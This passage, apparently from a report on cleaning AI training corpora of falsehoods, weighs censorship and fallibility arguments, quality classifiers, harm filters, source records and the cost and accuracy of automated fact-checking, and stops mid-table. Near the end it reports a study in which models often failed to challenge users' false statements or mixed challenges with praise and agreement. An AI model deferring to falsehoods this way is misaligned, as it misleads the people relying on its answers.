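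Deleting those pages would not have stopped the scientists, who made their case in journals and letters. A more serious worry is that a verdict can perpetuate itself. Evans and colleagues describe a body that judges truth partly by its own earlier verdicts, or with the help of AI systems it has already approved as truthful, so its first mistakes could last a long time. An editing model trained on a previously cleaned corpus could preserve mistakes in the same way.

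Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the original pages and treating every cleaned version as provisional. When the WHO changed its guidance, they could have cleaned the originals again and trained the next model on the result. An uncleaned corpus also lags behind the evidence, because pages that repeat the March 2020 guidance are still online. A developer who wants a model to learn the newer finding may have to remove the old pages, or at least date them.

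Dissenters who were right are also easier to remember than those who were wrong. In the spring of 2020, other pages claimed that 5G phone masts were spreading the virus, and people in Britain set masts on fire. A developer who kept everything that contradicted the WHO, in case it later proved right, would have kept this claim as well as the claim that the virus was airborne. A virus cannot travel by radio, but by March 2020 nobody had done enough research to rule out airborne spread. The WHO's mistake was to state as fact something that was still uncertain. A developer could have avoided that mistake by deleting only claims that thorough research had shown to be false.

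### The duty to choose well

The opposing case begins with the fact that developers have to choose what to train on. Penedo and colleagues, for example, discarded more than half of the English text they had gathered for FineWeb before anyone could train on it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers must take some position on every political topic, and that even doing nothing favours a side. If so, developers cannot escape responsibility by claiming to be neutral.

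This leaves open how a developer should choose. Some choices involve much less judgement about truth than others. Removing duplicate pages, for example, changes how often a claim appears in the training data without anyone deciding whether it is true. To show that developers should sometimes decide whether claims are true, one also needs a premise about harm.

*How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes harms that developers can foresee. Some people make money by undermining trust in medicine, and posts that question medical science spread much further on social media than posts that support it, so such material may be overrepresented in training data. On obscure topics, which the article calls data voids, a hostile group can easily write most of the available text. A company that knows this and trains on the text anyway bears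 some responsibility for its model's output.

Its users also have little choice but to trust someone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a child can take two medicines together. The parent can't run a trial and may not know which websites to believe. A pharmacist who answered by repeating whatever most people said online would be negligent, and it's hard to see why a company that sells answers should owe the parent less care.

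Zhang (2024) replies in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* that AI companies did not create these risks, which exist throughout the information ecosystem, and that a zero-risk policy makes no sense because nobody can reach absolute truth. This is a good answer to a demand for perfection but a much weaker one to a demand for reasonable care, since a wholesaler who sells contaminated flour is at fault even if the farmer contaminated it.

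A better reply is that the duty applies to a model's answers, regardless of what is in its training data. If a developer can make the answer about the medicines reliable through post-training, or by having the model consult a drug database, the parent has no reason to care what remains in the corpus. The developer then has a duty to clean the corpus only if false claims from it still appear in the answers, or if cleaning is the cheaper way to keep them out.

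### A standard of truthfulness, and who might capture it

*Truthful AI* makes the fullest case for holding AI systems to a standard, and it too concentrates on what they say, though it lists filtering the training data as one way to meet the standard. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. In one version, human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement for accuracy, and it is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. A chatbot that said in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne would have made a false statement, but perhaps not a negligent one.

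Some writers would hold AI to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people, for three reasons. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. One system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. And limits on AI speech leave humans free to say what they like.

But Evans and colleagues also warn that the body applying the standard could become a tool of censorship. In a politicised field, those in power might appoint sympathetic judges to decide which statements are false. Evans and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if rules stop an AI system from expressing an opinion, however carefully qualified. They would let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. A model can only offer dissenting views that it has learned about, so deleting those views from the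 corpus would weaken this safeguard.

### Which arguments apply to which questions

The arguments are stronger for some questions than for others. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if the answer is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly, whether the investigation takes minutes or years of training. Other factual questions still divide people who have investigated them thoroughly. In a value dispute, people can disagree even when they agree on the facts.

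| Question | Fallibility | Concentrated power | Change | Duty to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: does smoking cause lung cancer? | Weak, after decades of open challenge | Moderate: outsiders can check the verdict, but interested parties may press for another | Weak, except for recent findings | Strong |
| Contested: do minimum wages cost jobs? | Strong | Strong | Strong | Report the evidence and the doubt |
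| Value dispute: should abortion be legal? | Strong, and Mill's main concern | Strongest | Slight: new findings can't settle it | Get the underlying facts right |

Evans and colleagues would penalise a confident answer on either side of a contested question and allow a cautious one. A developer can follow that rule without removing either side's pages from the training data. A developer who deletes one side's arguments in a dispute over values cannot defend the decision on grounds of accuracy, although the duty to users still covers facts such as how Kansas voted on abortion. Ferentinos and colleagues favour giving authoritative sources extra weight on sensitive topics, but they also urge caution about interfering with political speech.

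Public controversy is a poor guide to whether the evidence settles a question. Evans and colleagues give the example of evolution and intelligent design, where powerful groups disagree but the evidence is clear. Tobacco companies had a strong incentive to make the link between smoking and cancer look more doubtful than it was.

Someone therefore has to sort the questions, and Mill would say that the problem arises again in the sorting. He complained about people who allow debate on whatever is doubtful but forbid it on some principle because "they are certain that it is certain". Deleting only harmful falsehoods has the same problem, because whether a belief is harmful is also a matter of opinion. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep the settled category small and open to appeal, but not to treat the link between smoking and cancer as an open question when someone asks about it.

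### Who else could decide

Much of the objection to developers ruling on truth is to their doing so alone and in secret. The simplest remedy is for developers to publish their criteria. For example, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest that a filter could give less weight to medical pages that mostly cite low-impact journals. If a developer published that rule, researchers could check whether it would have cut early work on airborne spread. Evans and colleagues want the bodies that judge AI statements to go further, by explaining some of their decisions in detail and keeping many verdicts under review. However, publishing the rules also helps spammers get around them.

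Outside reviewers could make or check the rulings. Evans and colleagues note that having several such bodies would make it harder for any single group to control what counts as true, but would also give someone more chances to capture one. Which effect is larger depends on how the bodies reach decisions. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. If any one of them can order a deletion, the chance that a captured body can do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single body. If a deletion needs three of the five votes, the chance that captured bodies can force one is about 0.9%. Independence is a generous assumption, since one government might put pressure on all five.

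Different groups could curate different corpora, and users could choose among the resulting models. This would restore some of the competition between editors that makes an encyclopedia harmless. Brown similarly suggests that governments could use antitrust law or public grants to encourage social media forums with different algorithms. But Abiri and Towfigh point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than exists in most minority languages, so the communities that disagree most with the default model could not build their own. People might also choose whichever model agreed with them. It would be cheaper to share one corpus and let several groups publish labels for it, which each developer could apply or ignore.

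Developers could also put less effort into fixing a model's beliefs and more into training it to revise them. Probability theory provides a test for this. If a model currently gives a claim *h* the probability P(*h*), and *e* stands for the evidence it might meet next, then

P(*h*) = Σ P(*e*) P(*h* | *e*),

where the sum runs over all the possible evidence. In words, a model that reasons well should expect its confidence, on average, to stay where it is. If its confidence in whatever it already believes regularly rises as it reasons, it is favouring its own side. Researchers can measure that drift without knowing which of the beliefs are true, so nobody has to rule on them. They can also reward a model for accurate forecasts, since events decide who was right. Whether habits learned from forecasting would carry over to history or ethics is uncertain.

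Such a model could have done better than the WHO in the spring of 2020. That March, one singer attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State with symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 people present fell ill. Suppose a model gave airborne spread a probability of 10%, and an outbreak like this was five times as likely if the virus was airborne. The report should have raised the probability to about 36%, which is far too high to treat the question as settled. But a model that revises its beliefs readily is also easier to mislead, because it is as easy to publish a made-up outbreak on a website as a real one.

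## Do quality filters and source records select true text?

Many developers already score every page they crawl for quality and keep some record of where it came from. Both methods work on trillions of tokens. Their designers weren't trying to select true statements, but quality scores might do so if clear writers also tend to be accurate, and source records might if knowing a page's source is enough to tell whether to believe it.

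### Grading pages for educational value

Penedo and colleagues built a widely used quality classifier to make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages. They worked in three steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren.
2. A far smaller model learned to predict those grades. It converts a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and calculates a score from it.
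3. The small model scored the whole of FineWeb, and the researchers dropped every page that scored below 3.

That left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus made from FineWeb. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Rewriting the same amount of text at the rate Nguyen and colleagues estimated would take about 2,200 times as long, which helps explain why developers filter whole corpora rather than rewrite them.

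Llama's instructions award points for qualities such as relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear style, but they don't mention accuracy. A clear geography lesson that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could earn full marks, unless Llama lowered the grade for the error without being told to. The small model is even less likely to penalize the error. Penedo and colleagues tested only how well its grades matched Llama's, and it achieved an F1 score of 82%.

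The filter makes models more knowledgeable. When Penedo and colleagues compared models with 1.71 billion parameters, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. This doesn't show that the pages it kept were truer, because a football report can be accurate and still teach nothing that helps on a science test. The FineWeb-Edu model was also worse at predicting text from 4chan and Reddit, so a filter like this already removes some of the text that would teach a model how mistaken people talk.

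*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, trained a classifier to distinguish about 200,000 good documents from about 200,000 random web pages. The good documents were synthetic answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers then kept the tenth of the web pages that most resembled the good documents. They also tried Wikipedia, which someone looking for accuracy would surely prefer to Reddit, as the source of good documents. Models trained on the pages selected this way scored 35.7 on the paper's main set of tests, compared with 41.0 when the good documents were the instruction answers and Reddit posts.

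What such a classifier measures can be written as a formula. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_H(*x*) / (*p*_H(*x*) + *p*_L(*x*)),

where *p*_H(*x*) is the probability of finding that page among the good examples and *p*_L(*x*) the probability of finding it in the ordinary crawl. A page four times as likely among the good examples scores 0.8. Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a well-written page would barely affect either probability, but changing its tone from chatty to explanatory could affect both a good deal.

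Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered in this way. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The researchers suggest that the filter works mainly by removing pages typical of the ordinary crawl, including the kind that had slipped into the good examples. They conclude that the "quality" these classifiers capture is closely related to style and subject. The classifiers are useful for reducing spam and broken pages, but that doesn't necessarily mean the remaining text has fewer errors.

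### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

If the score depends on style, rewriting a page should change the score even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, restructure each page like a Wikipedia article while preserving its content, then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

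| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, Wikipedia style | Rewrites that newly reached the cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

(The paper's summary puts the FineWeb-Edu figure at about 7%.) The average score rose in all 26 subject areas examined. A change of 6% is large compared with the share of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu keeps, which is only about 9%. If someone rewrote the whole web in this style, the filter might let through well over 50% more text.

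The large model's grades are part of the problem. Three people each graded 100 of the pages using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a later Llama model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Some of the rewrites may also have deserved their higher scores, since a page without clutter is easier to learn from.

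The experiment didn't test false pages, but its result likely applies to them too. A faithful rewrite keeps a page's errors, so a better style should help a false page as much as a true one, and anyone with a chatbot can now supply that style. A retired engineer's correct explanation of why a bridge failed will probably fall below the cut-off if it appears in a badly punctuated forum post.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from news sources rated high or low for factual reliability, and found no statistically significant difference between their quality scores (p = 0.085). The ratings applied to whole outlets, and even an unreliable outlet prints many true articles, so the study could have missed a small difference. Newer classifiers might do better, but the designs of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers give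 little reason to expect it.

### Asking for accuracy

Some developers have added accuracy to the grading instructions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, used a classifier trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar and several other qualities at once. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) gave factual accuracy its own score.

Their method relies on comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini read two excerpts of up to 512 tokens each and gave a probability that one was more accurate than the other. A smaller model then learned to give each excerpt a score *s* such that the probability of preferring excerpt *j* to excerpt *i* is

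1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_j − *s*_i)).

For instance, a lead of 2 points means a preference of about 88%. After training on 200,000 pairs, the small model could score pages one at a time, and it scored 322 million in about three days on 32 chips.

On pairs it had not seen, the small model picked the same winner as GPT-4.1-mini about 92% of the time, averaged over accuracy and five other criteria. It imitates GPT-4.1-mini well, but Garrod and colleagues did not compare the accuracy scores with a set of known facts. Like the judge in Yang's count, GPT-4.1-mini worked without reference works, so the small model may have learned popular misconceptions from it. The scores also seem to reflect whether a text is fiction. Preschool materials split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the researchers suggest that fairy tales may explain the split.

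Garrod and colleagues then kept only the pages above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included them. It averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 38.1% for FineWeb-Edu. They also accidentally produced a version with a looser threshold for accuracy and a stricter one for structure, which averaged 39.6%. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between the two could be chance. None of the nine tests was designed to catch misconceptions, so the results don't show whether selecting pages by accuracy score made the model more accurate.

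Agreement between models is also unusually low for correctness. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives every page in its corpus twelve labels, including "technical correctness". To choose a labelling model, it compared three large candidates with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On random pages, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with those two averaged 0.80 across all the labels but only 0.60 for correctness (1 is perfect agreement). The two Qwen candidates scored 0.52 for correctness. The model that labelled the whole corpus has half a billion parameters. It agreed with the reference models on correctness better than the larger model it was trained to imitate, but a model that small can't store most of the facts needed to check a page.

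### What harm filters remove by mistake

Many developers also filter out hateful, sexual or dangerous text. These filters show what happens when a developer removes pages for their content, as a filter for falsehood would have to.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified people named in the text and used the database Wikidata to sort them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

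| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
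| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Under each of the harm filters (the first five rows), a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions, although the gap is negligible with Perspective. Some of these removals may be justified. The occupation that the harm filters removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to exclude pornography. Other removals are harder to defend. The five terms from the hate-speech list that appeared most often in the samples included "married to" and "slave", a word that historians of the Atlantic slave trade must use.

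The two quality filters in the last rows removed far more text, but they were bad at removing harm. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. One likely reason flagged sentences were kept more often than average is that words such as "slave" appear in serious writing.

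A better filter would separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents one called HarmFormer. One of its categories, ideological harm, covers health disinformation and conspiracy theories, so HarmFormer comes closer than the other filters to detecting falsehood. A page that spreads a conspiracy theory counts as toxic, while a BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat counts as "topical" and should stay in the training data.

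HarmFormer was trained on labels from GPT-4o, and Mendu and colleagues tested it against other GPT-4o labels. Of the pages it flagged for sexual content, 92% had that label, and it found 88% of the pages that did. For ideological harm, the figures were only 64% and 57%. Across all categories, most false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. A filter for falsehood would have the same problem with articles that quote a rumour to refute it, and deleting those articles would leave the rumour in the corpus with fewer refutations.

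Mendu and colleagues also had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three corpora. Toxic ideological pages made up 0.2% of raw Common Crawl, but 0.5% of C4 and 0.6% of FineWeb, which are both filtered. The filters had removed many shopping pages, so pages about news, health and politics, harmful or not, made up a larger share of what remained. GPT-4o found only 57% of the ideological pages that human experts identified in a smaller test, but it labeled all three corpora using the same instructions. Valuable discussion of harmful subjects also rose, from 3.4% of pages in Common Crawl to 10.6% in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues argue that keyword filters strip out such discussion, but their figures don't show this.

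### What a source record proves

A quality score depends only on a page's text. A provenance record covers what the text may not reveal: who published it, when, on what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. Developers can establish these facts in several ways, and an old newspaper story shows the limits of each.

In August 1835 the New York paper *The Sun* published a hoax claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen winged people on the Moon through a new telescope. Suppose a library scans the paper, a developer adds the scan to a corpus, and a model later repeats the story.

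| Method | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | The corpus contains scanned American newspapers, and the developer corrected scanning errors |
| Licence audit | The copyright has expired, so anyone may use the text |
| Signed content credential | The scan came from this library, and nobody has altered the file since |
| Output tracing | The model's sentence about winged people matches this article |

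Every one of these records could be valid, and there would still be nobody on the Moon.

Developers choose what to document. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any filtering for harm. Other reports were vague. The one on Google's Gemma, for example, said little more than that its makers used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

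A licence audit checks whether a developer may use a text, which has no direct connection with whether the text is accurate. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind the largest openly licensed corpus checked authors' lifespans and the dates of works when they couldn't rely on a library's own guarantee. Choosing text by permission can even make the selection less accurate. Copyright expires with age, so the corpus includes many eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and newspapers, with the medicine and chemistry of their time. Langlais and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of use restrict 45% of C4, and that outright blocks on crawling, which cover 5%, disproportionately affect high-quality sources.

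With content credentials, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed. A forged BBC article would lack a valid BBC signature, but that would expose it only if readers expected the BBC to sign its work. Crawlers usually extract plain text from web pages and discard the rest, so a developer would have to check the signature before extraction and record the result in the corpus.

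Output tracing starts from a model's answer and works backwards. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have learned the words there, but doesn't prove that it did, since the same sentence may appear on thousands of pages and a paraphrase on thousands more. Tracing can also help diagnose errors. If the model's claim about the Moon matches an article, the developer can check that source. If nothing in the corpus resembles the claim, the model probably made it up, in which case cleaning the corpus would not have prevented it. Tracing requires a searchable copy of the corpus, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

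### How much text has a usable record

Web corpora generally keep each page's address, which is enough for the experiments that put a domain name in front of each document, but few keep much else. Langlais and colleagues say that most web data lacks the metadata needed to determine whether it is openly licensed.

Common Corpus shows how much text a group can collect when it insists on better records. It holds almost exactly 2 trillion tokens, the "vast majority" of which have both a source address and a licence. The Common Pile, a similar collection in English, has about 1 trillion. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models have trained on between 14 and 36 trillion. A developer that used only text with a known source and licence would therefore have between a seventh and an eighteenth as much as those models used, unless it bought more. The text would also be different, since a check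 of FineWeb's thousand largest domains found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus.

Digitizing old documents introduces errors that their authors didn't make. Scanning software misreads letters and digits, so an accurate table of grain prices can enter the corpus with a zero missing. Langlais and colleagues built tools to correct such mistakes. In this case a source record can help with accuracy, because someone who doubts a figure can check the page image.

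### Removing a source later

Source records also let developers revise their decisions about what to include. Developers who wanted to drop the March 2020 advice that COVID-19 was not airborne could have found much of it by searching for health agencies' pages from that spring, if they had kept the address and date of every page. They could also find the pages from a website that turned out to publish invented articles. Someone would still have to decide that the source was wrong, but they could decide once for a whole site instead of page by page, and reverse the decision if the site proved reliable.

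Copies are harder to deal with. A search for the health agency won't find a blog that repeated the advice in its own words, because the blog has a different address and perhaps a later date. Deleting a source also doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. When researchers found child abuse material in LAION, a collection of images and captions, its makers could withdraw it and release it again without the suspected images. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, couldn't do the same after complaints about the model's training text, and took down the whole model.

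## Can claims be fact-checked across a whole corpus?

A fact-checking program compares claims with evidence. It could catch false claims that quality filters and source records would miss, such as one on a well-written page or in a blog that has reworded a health agency's outdated advice. But it has to examine claims one at a time, and a corpus may contain hundreds of billions of them.

### From page to verdict

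In November 2024, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, when a minister appointed him to design a new ministry building in Rio de Janeiro. The sentence is one of the test cases that Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. A program would check it in four steps:

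1. Split the sentence into claims that each state one thing, such as "he was 29 in 1936".
2. Make each claim stand alone, by replacing "he" with "Lúcio Costa" and adding any missing date or place.
3. Retrieve evidence. Wikipedia's article on Costa gives a birth date of 27 February 1902.
4. Reach a verdict. Costa turned 34 in 1936, so the claim conflicts with the evidence.

Some systems also look for an existing fact-check of the same claim before they search for evidence, as in the pipeline that *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes.

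Splitting a page into claims can change what the page said. Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 short Wikipedia passages into 89,300 claims, and kept 1,880 that seemed to conflict with something else in Wikipedia. Human annotators threw out about half of those because the claim didn't match its passage. A garbled claim is especially likely to look like a contradiction, so the error rate among ordinary claims must be much lower, but splitting errors are concentrated among the claims that a checker flags.

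A true claim can look false without its context. One extracted claim was that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, while Wikipedia's article on the gunsmith Jonathan Browning says 1805. Both dates are right, because the claim is about the gunsmith's son. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things that share a name. Missing dates cause a similar problem. In a Japanese test built by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

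Some models are more likely to accept claims as true when they see the surrounding text, although that context should help them check. Niwa and colleagues took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading social media posts. When they also showed a small model, LLM-jp-4, the whole answer, the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. The full answer made much less difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

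The third step fails when the program doesn't find the right evidence or can't pick it out. Niwa and colleagues measured this by giving models the same claims with different amounts of help. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information). Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four smaller open models |
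|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The claim and the deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| The claim and the page around that passage | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| The claim and extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The extracts in the last row included the deciding passage, so a program that had to run its own search would probably do worse. Sometimes there is no deciding passage to find. Three professional annotators who had about nine pages per claim from government, news and other vetted sites could not decide 29% of the claims.

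A checker can reach the wrong verdict even with good evidence. One Wikipedia article gives the 2023 value of a five-cent subway fare from 1904 as $2, and another gives it as $1.70. A strict checker would call this a contradiction, but the first article may have rounded. Models also misread documents. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the latest models from four big American developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Its remedy is to break each claim into parts and have more than one independent reader check each part.

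Wording has a smaller effect. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had 11 models check scientific claims against tables and figures. Rewriting the claims in a cautious tone rarely changed accuracy much, but it made every model more likely to say that the evidence supported a claim, including claims the evidence refuted. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a cautious claim asserts less.

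### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues seem to have run the largest test of such a system on a real reference work. Their program, CLAIRE, looks for claims in the English Wikipedia that conflict with other claims there. It runs on GPT-4o and alternates between searching and evaluating what it has found, for up to ten steps, so the results of one search can guide the next. It can also look up how two similarly named things differ, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person makes the final decision.

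CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3% of the 478 claims in a test set, compared with 59% for calling every claim consistent. Given one claim of each kind, CLAIRE scored the inconsistent one higher about three times in four (an AUROC of 75.1%). The test was hard because an earlier filter had removed most of the claims that nothing seemed to contradict. A simpler program that searched once and judged once was almost as accurate, at 69.0%.

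The researchers estimated how common contradictions are by running CLAIRE on 700 randomly sampled Wikipedia claims. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. With a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, that implies between 38 million and 122 million inconsistent claims in Wikipedia. The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the 656 claims it didn't flag.

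However, 3.3% is not an error rate, because it includes correct claims that conflict with a mistake elsewhere and leaves out mistakes that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. A contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong, but not which one. To find out which of the two articles on Costa's age to change, an editor has to consult an outside source. Counting how many articles give each version would favour the more common one, whether or not it was correct.

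Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice. Each editor spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on a different article with the other tools. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on a typical article might be smaller. The editors' main complaints included that CLAIRE was slow and raised false alarms.

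In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked GPT-5 every day for a month to find an error in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page. Bayer judged that the model had found at least one real error in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer accepted 38 of the 56 errors it reported, so about a third were false alarms.

The answer keys for tests of fact-checking programs contain errors too. FEVEROUS, a widely used test, labels claims by whether Wikipedia supports them, but Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported. Experts' first labels for *DeepFact* (2026), a test of claims from long research reports, were only 60.8% accurate, and three rounds of audits raised this to 90.9%. Some of the mistakes that researchers attribute to fact-checking programs are therefore probably mistakes in the answer key.

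### How accurate are the models?

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The models had no evidence to consult and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Share of all claims it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
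| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

The last column multiplies the other two results. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but it declined to classify so many claims that the older GPT-3.5 classified more claims correctly overall. For cleaning a corpus, declining is better than guessing, because the developer can leave a doubtful claim alone. But a checker that declines as often as GPT-4o leaves nearly half the corpus unchecked.

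All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o scored 64.8% on claims stated as facts and 78.8% on opinions. GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian. GPT-4o was also more accurate on claims that postdate its training data (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%). Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may judge partly by how a claim sounds. If so, they would struggle to catch an error such as a misplaced zero in a soberly written article.

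Models check claims much better when they have the right evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models hardly ever cited a page and did worse with search than without it. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score was 0.90. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, though, so the models mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its rating. The result suggests that models can reuse existing fact-checks, but it is not a good measure of how well they weigh evidence.

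Models did better in the 2026 results but were still far from reliable. Given the relevant page, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 74% and 75% of the claims in the Japanese test. Both were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details (67% versus 77% for Sonnet 5). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Models also don't always challenge an error that they could recognise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in five languages. Some prompts were direct questions about whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for papers about it. The models challenged the false statement in only 65.3% of their answers to the students and professors, and most models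 did so less often than when asked directly. In 29.4% of those answers, they mixed a challenge with praise or agreement.

A model that is summarising or restyling web pages will probably leave errors in the same way, so a developer would have to explicitly ask it whether the claims are true. Starting a model's answer with "Wait a minute" made it challenge false statements more often, but in some cases it also challenged more true ones.

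### What a check costs

Human checking is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators' judgements. The annotators who worked with CLAIRE's findings averaged 6.5 minutes per claim, or about $1.70 at the study's minimum rate of $16 an hour.

Programs cost much less, but paid web searches add up, at an assumed 2.5 cents each. Reading the evidence can be very cheap. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which fact-checks comments in peer reviews, matches the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. Jev, a small model in that study, costs $0.042 per million tokens it reads.

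The last column of the next table multiplies these prices by 300 billion. That is the number of checkable claims in a corpus the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens), assuming one claim every 50 tokens.

| Method | Cost per claim | Cost for 300 billion claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three human annotators | $7.50 | $2.25 trillion |
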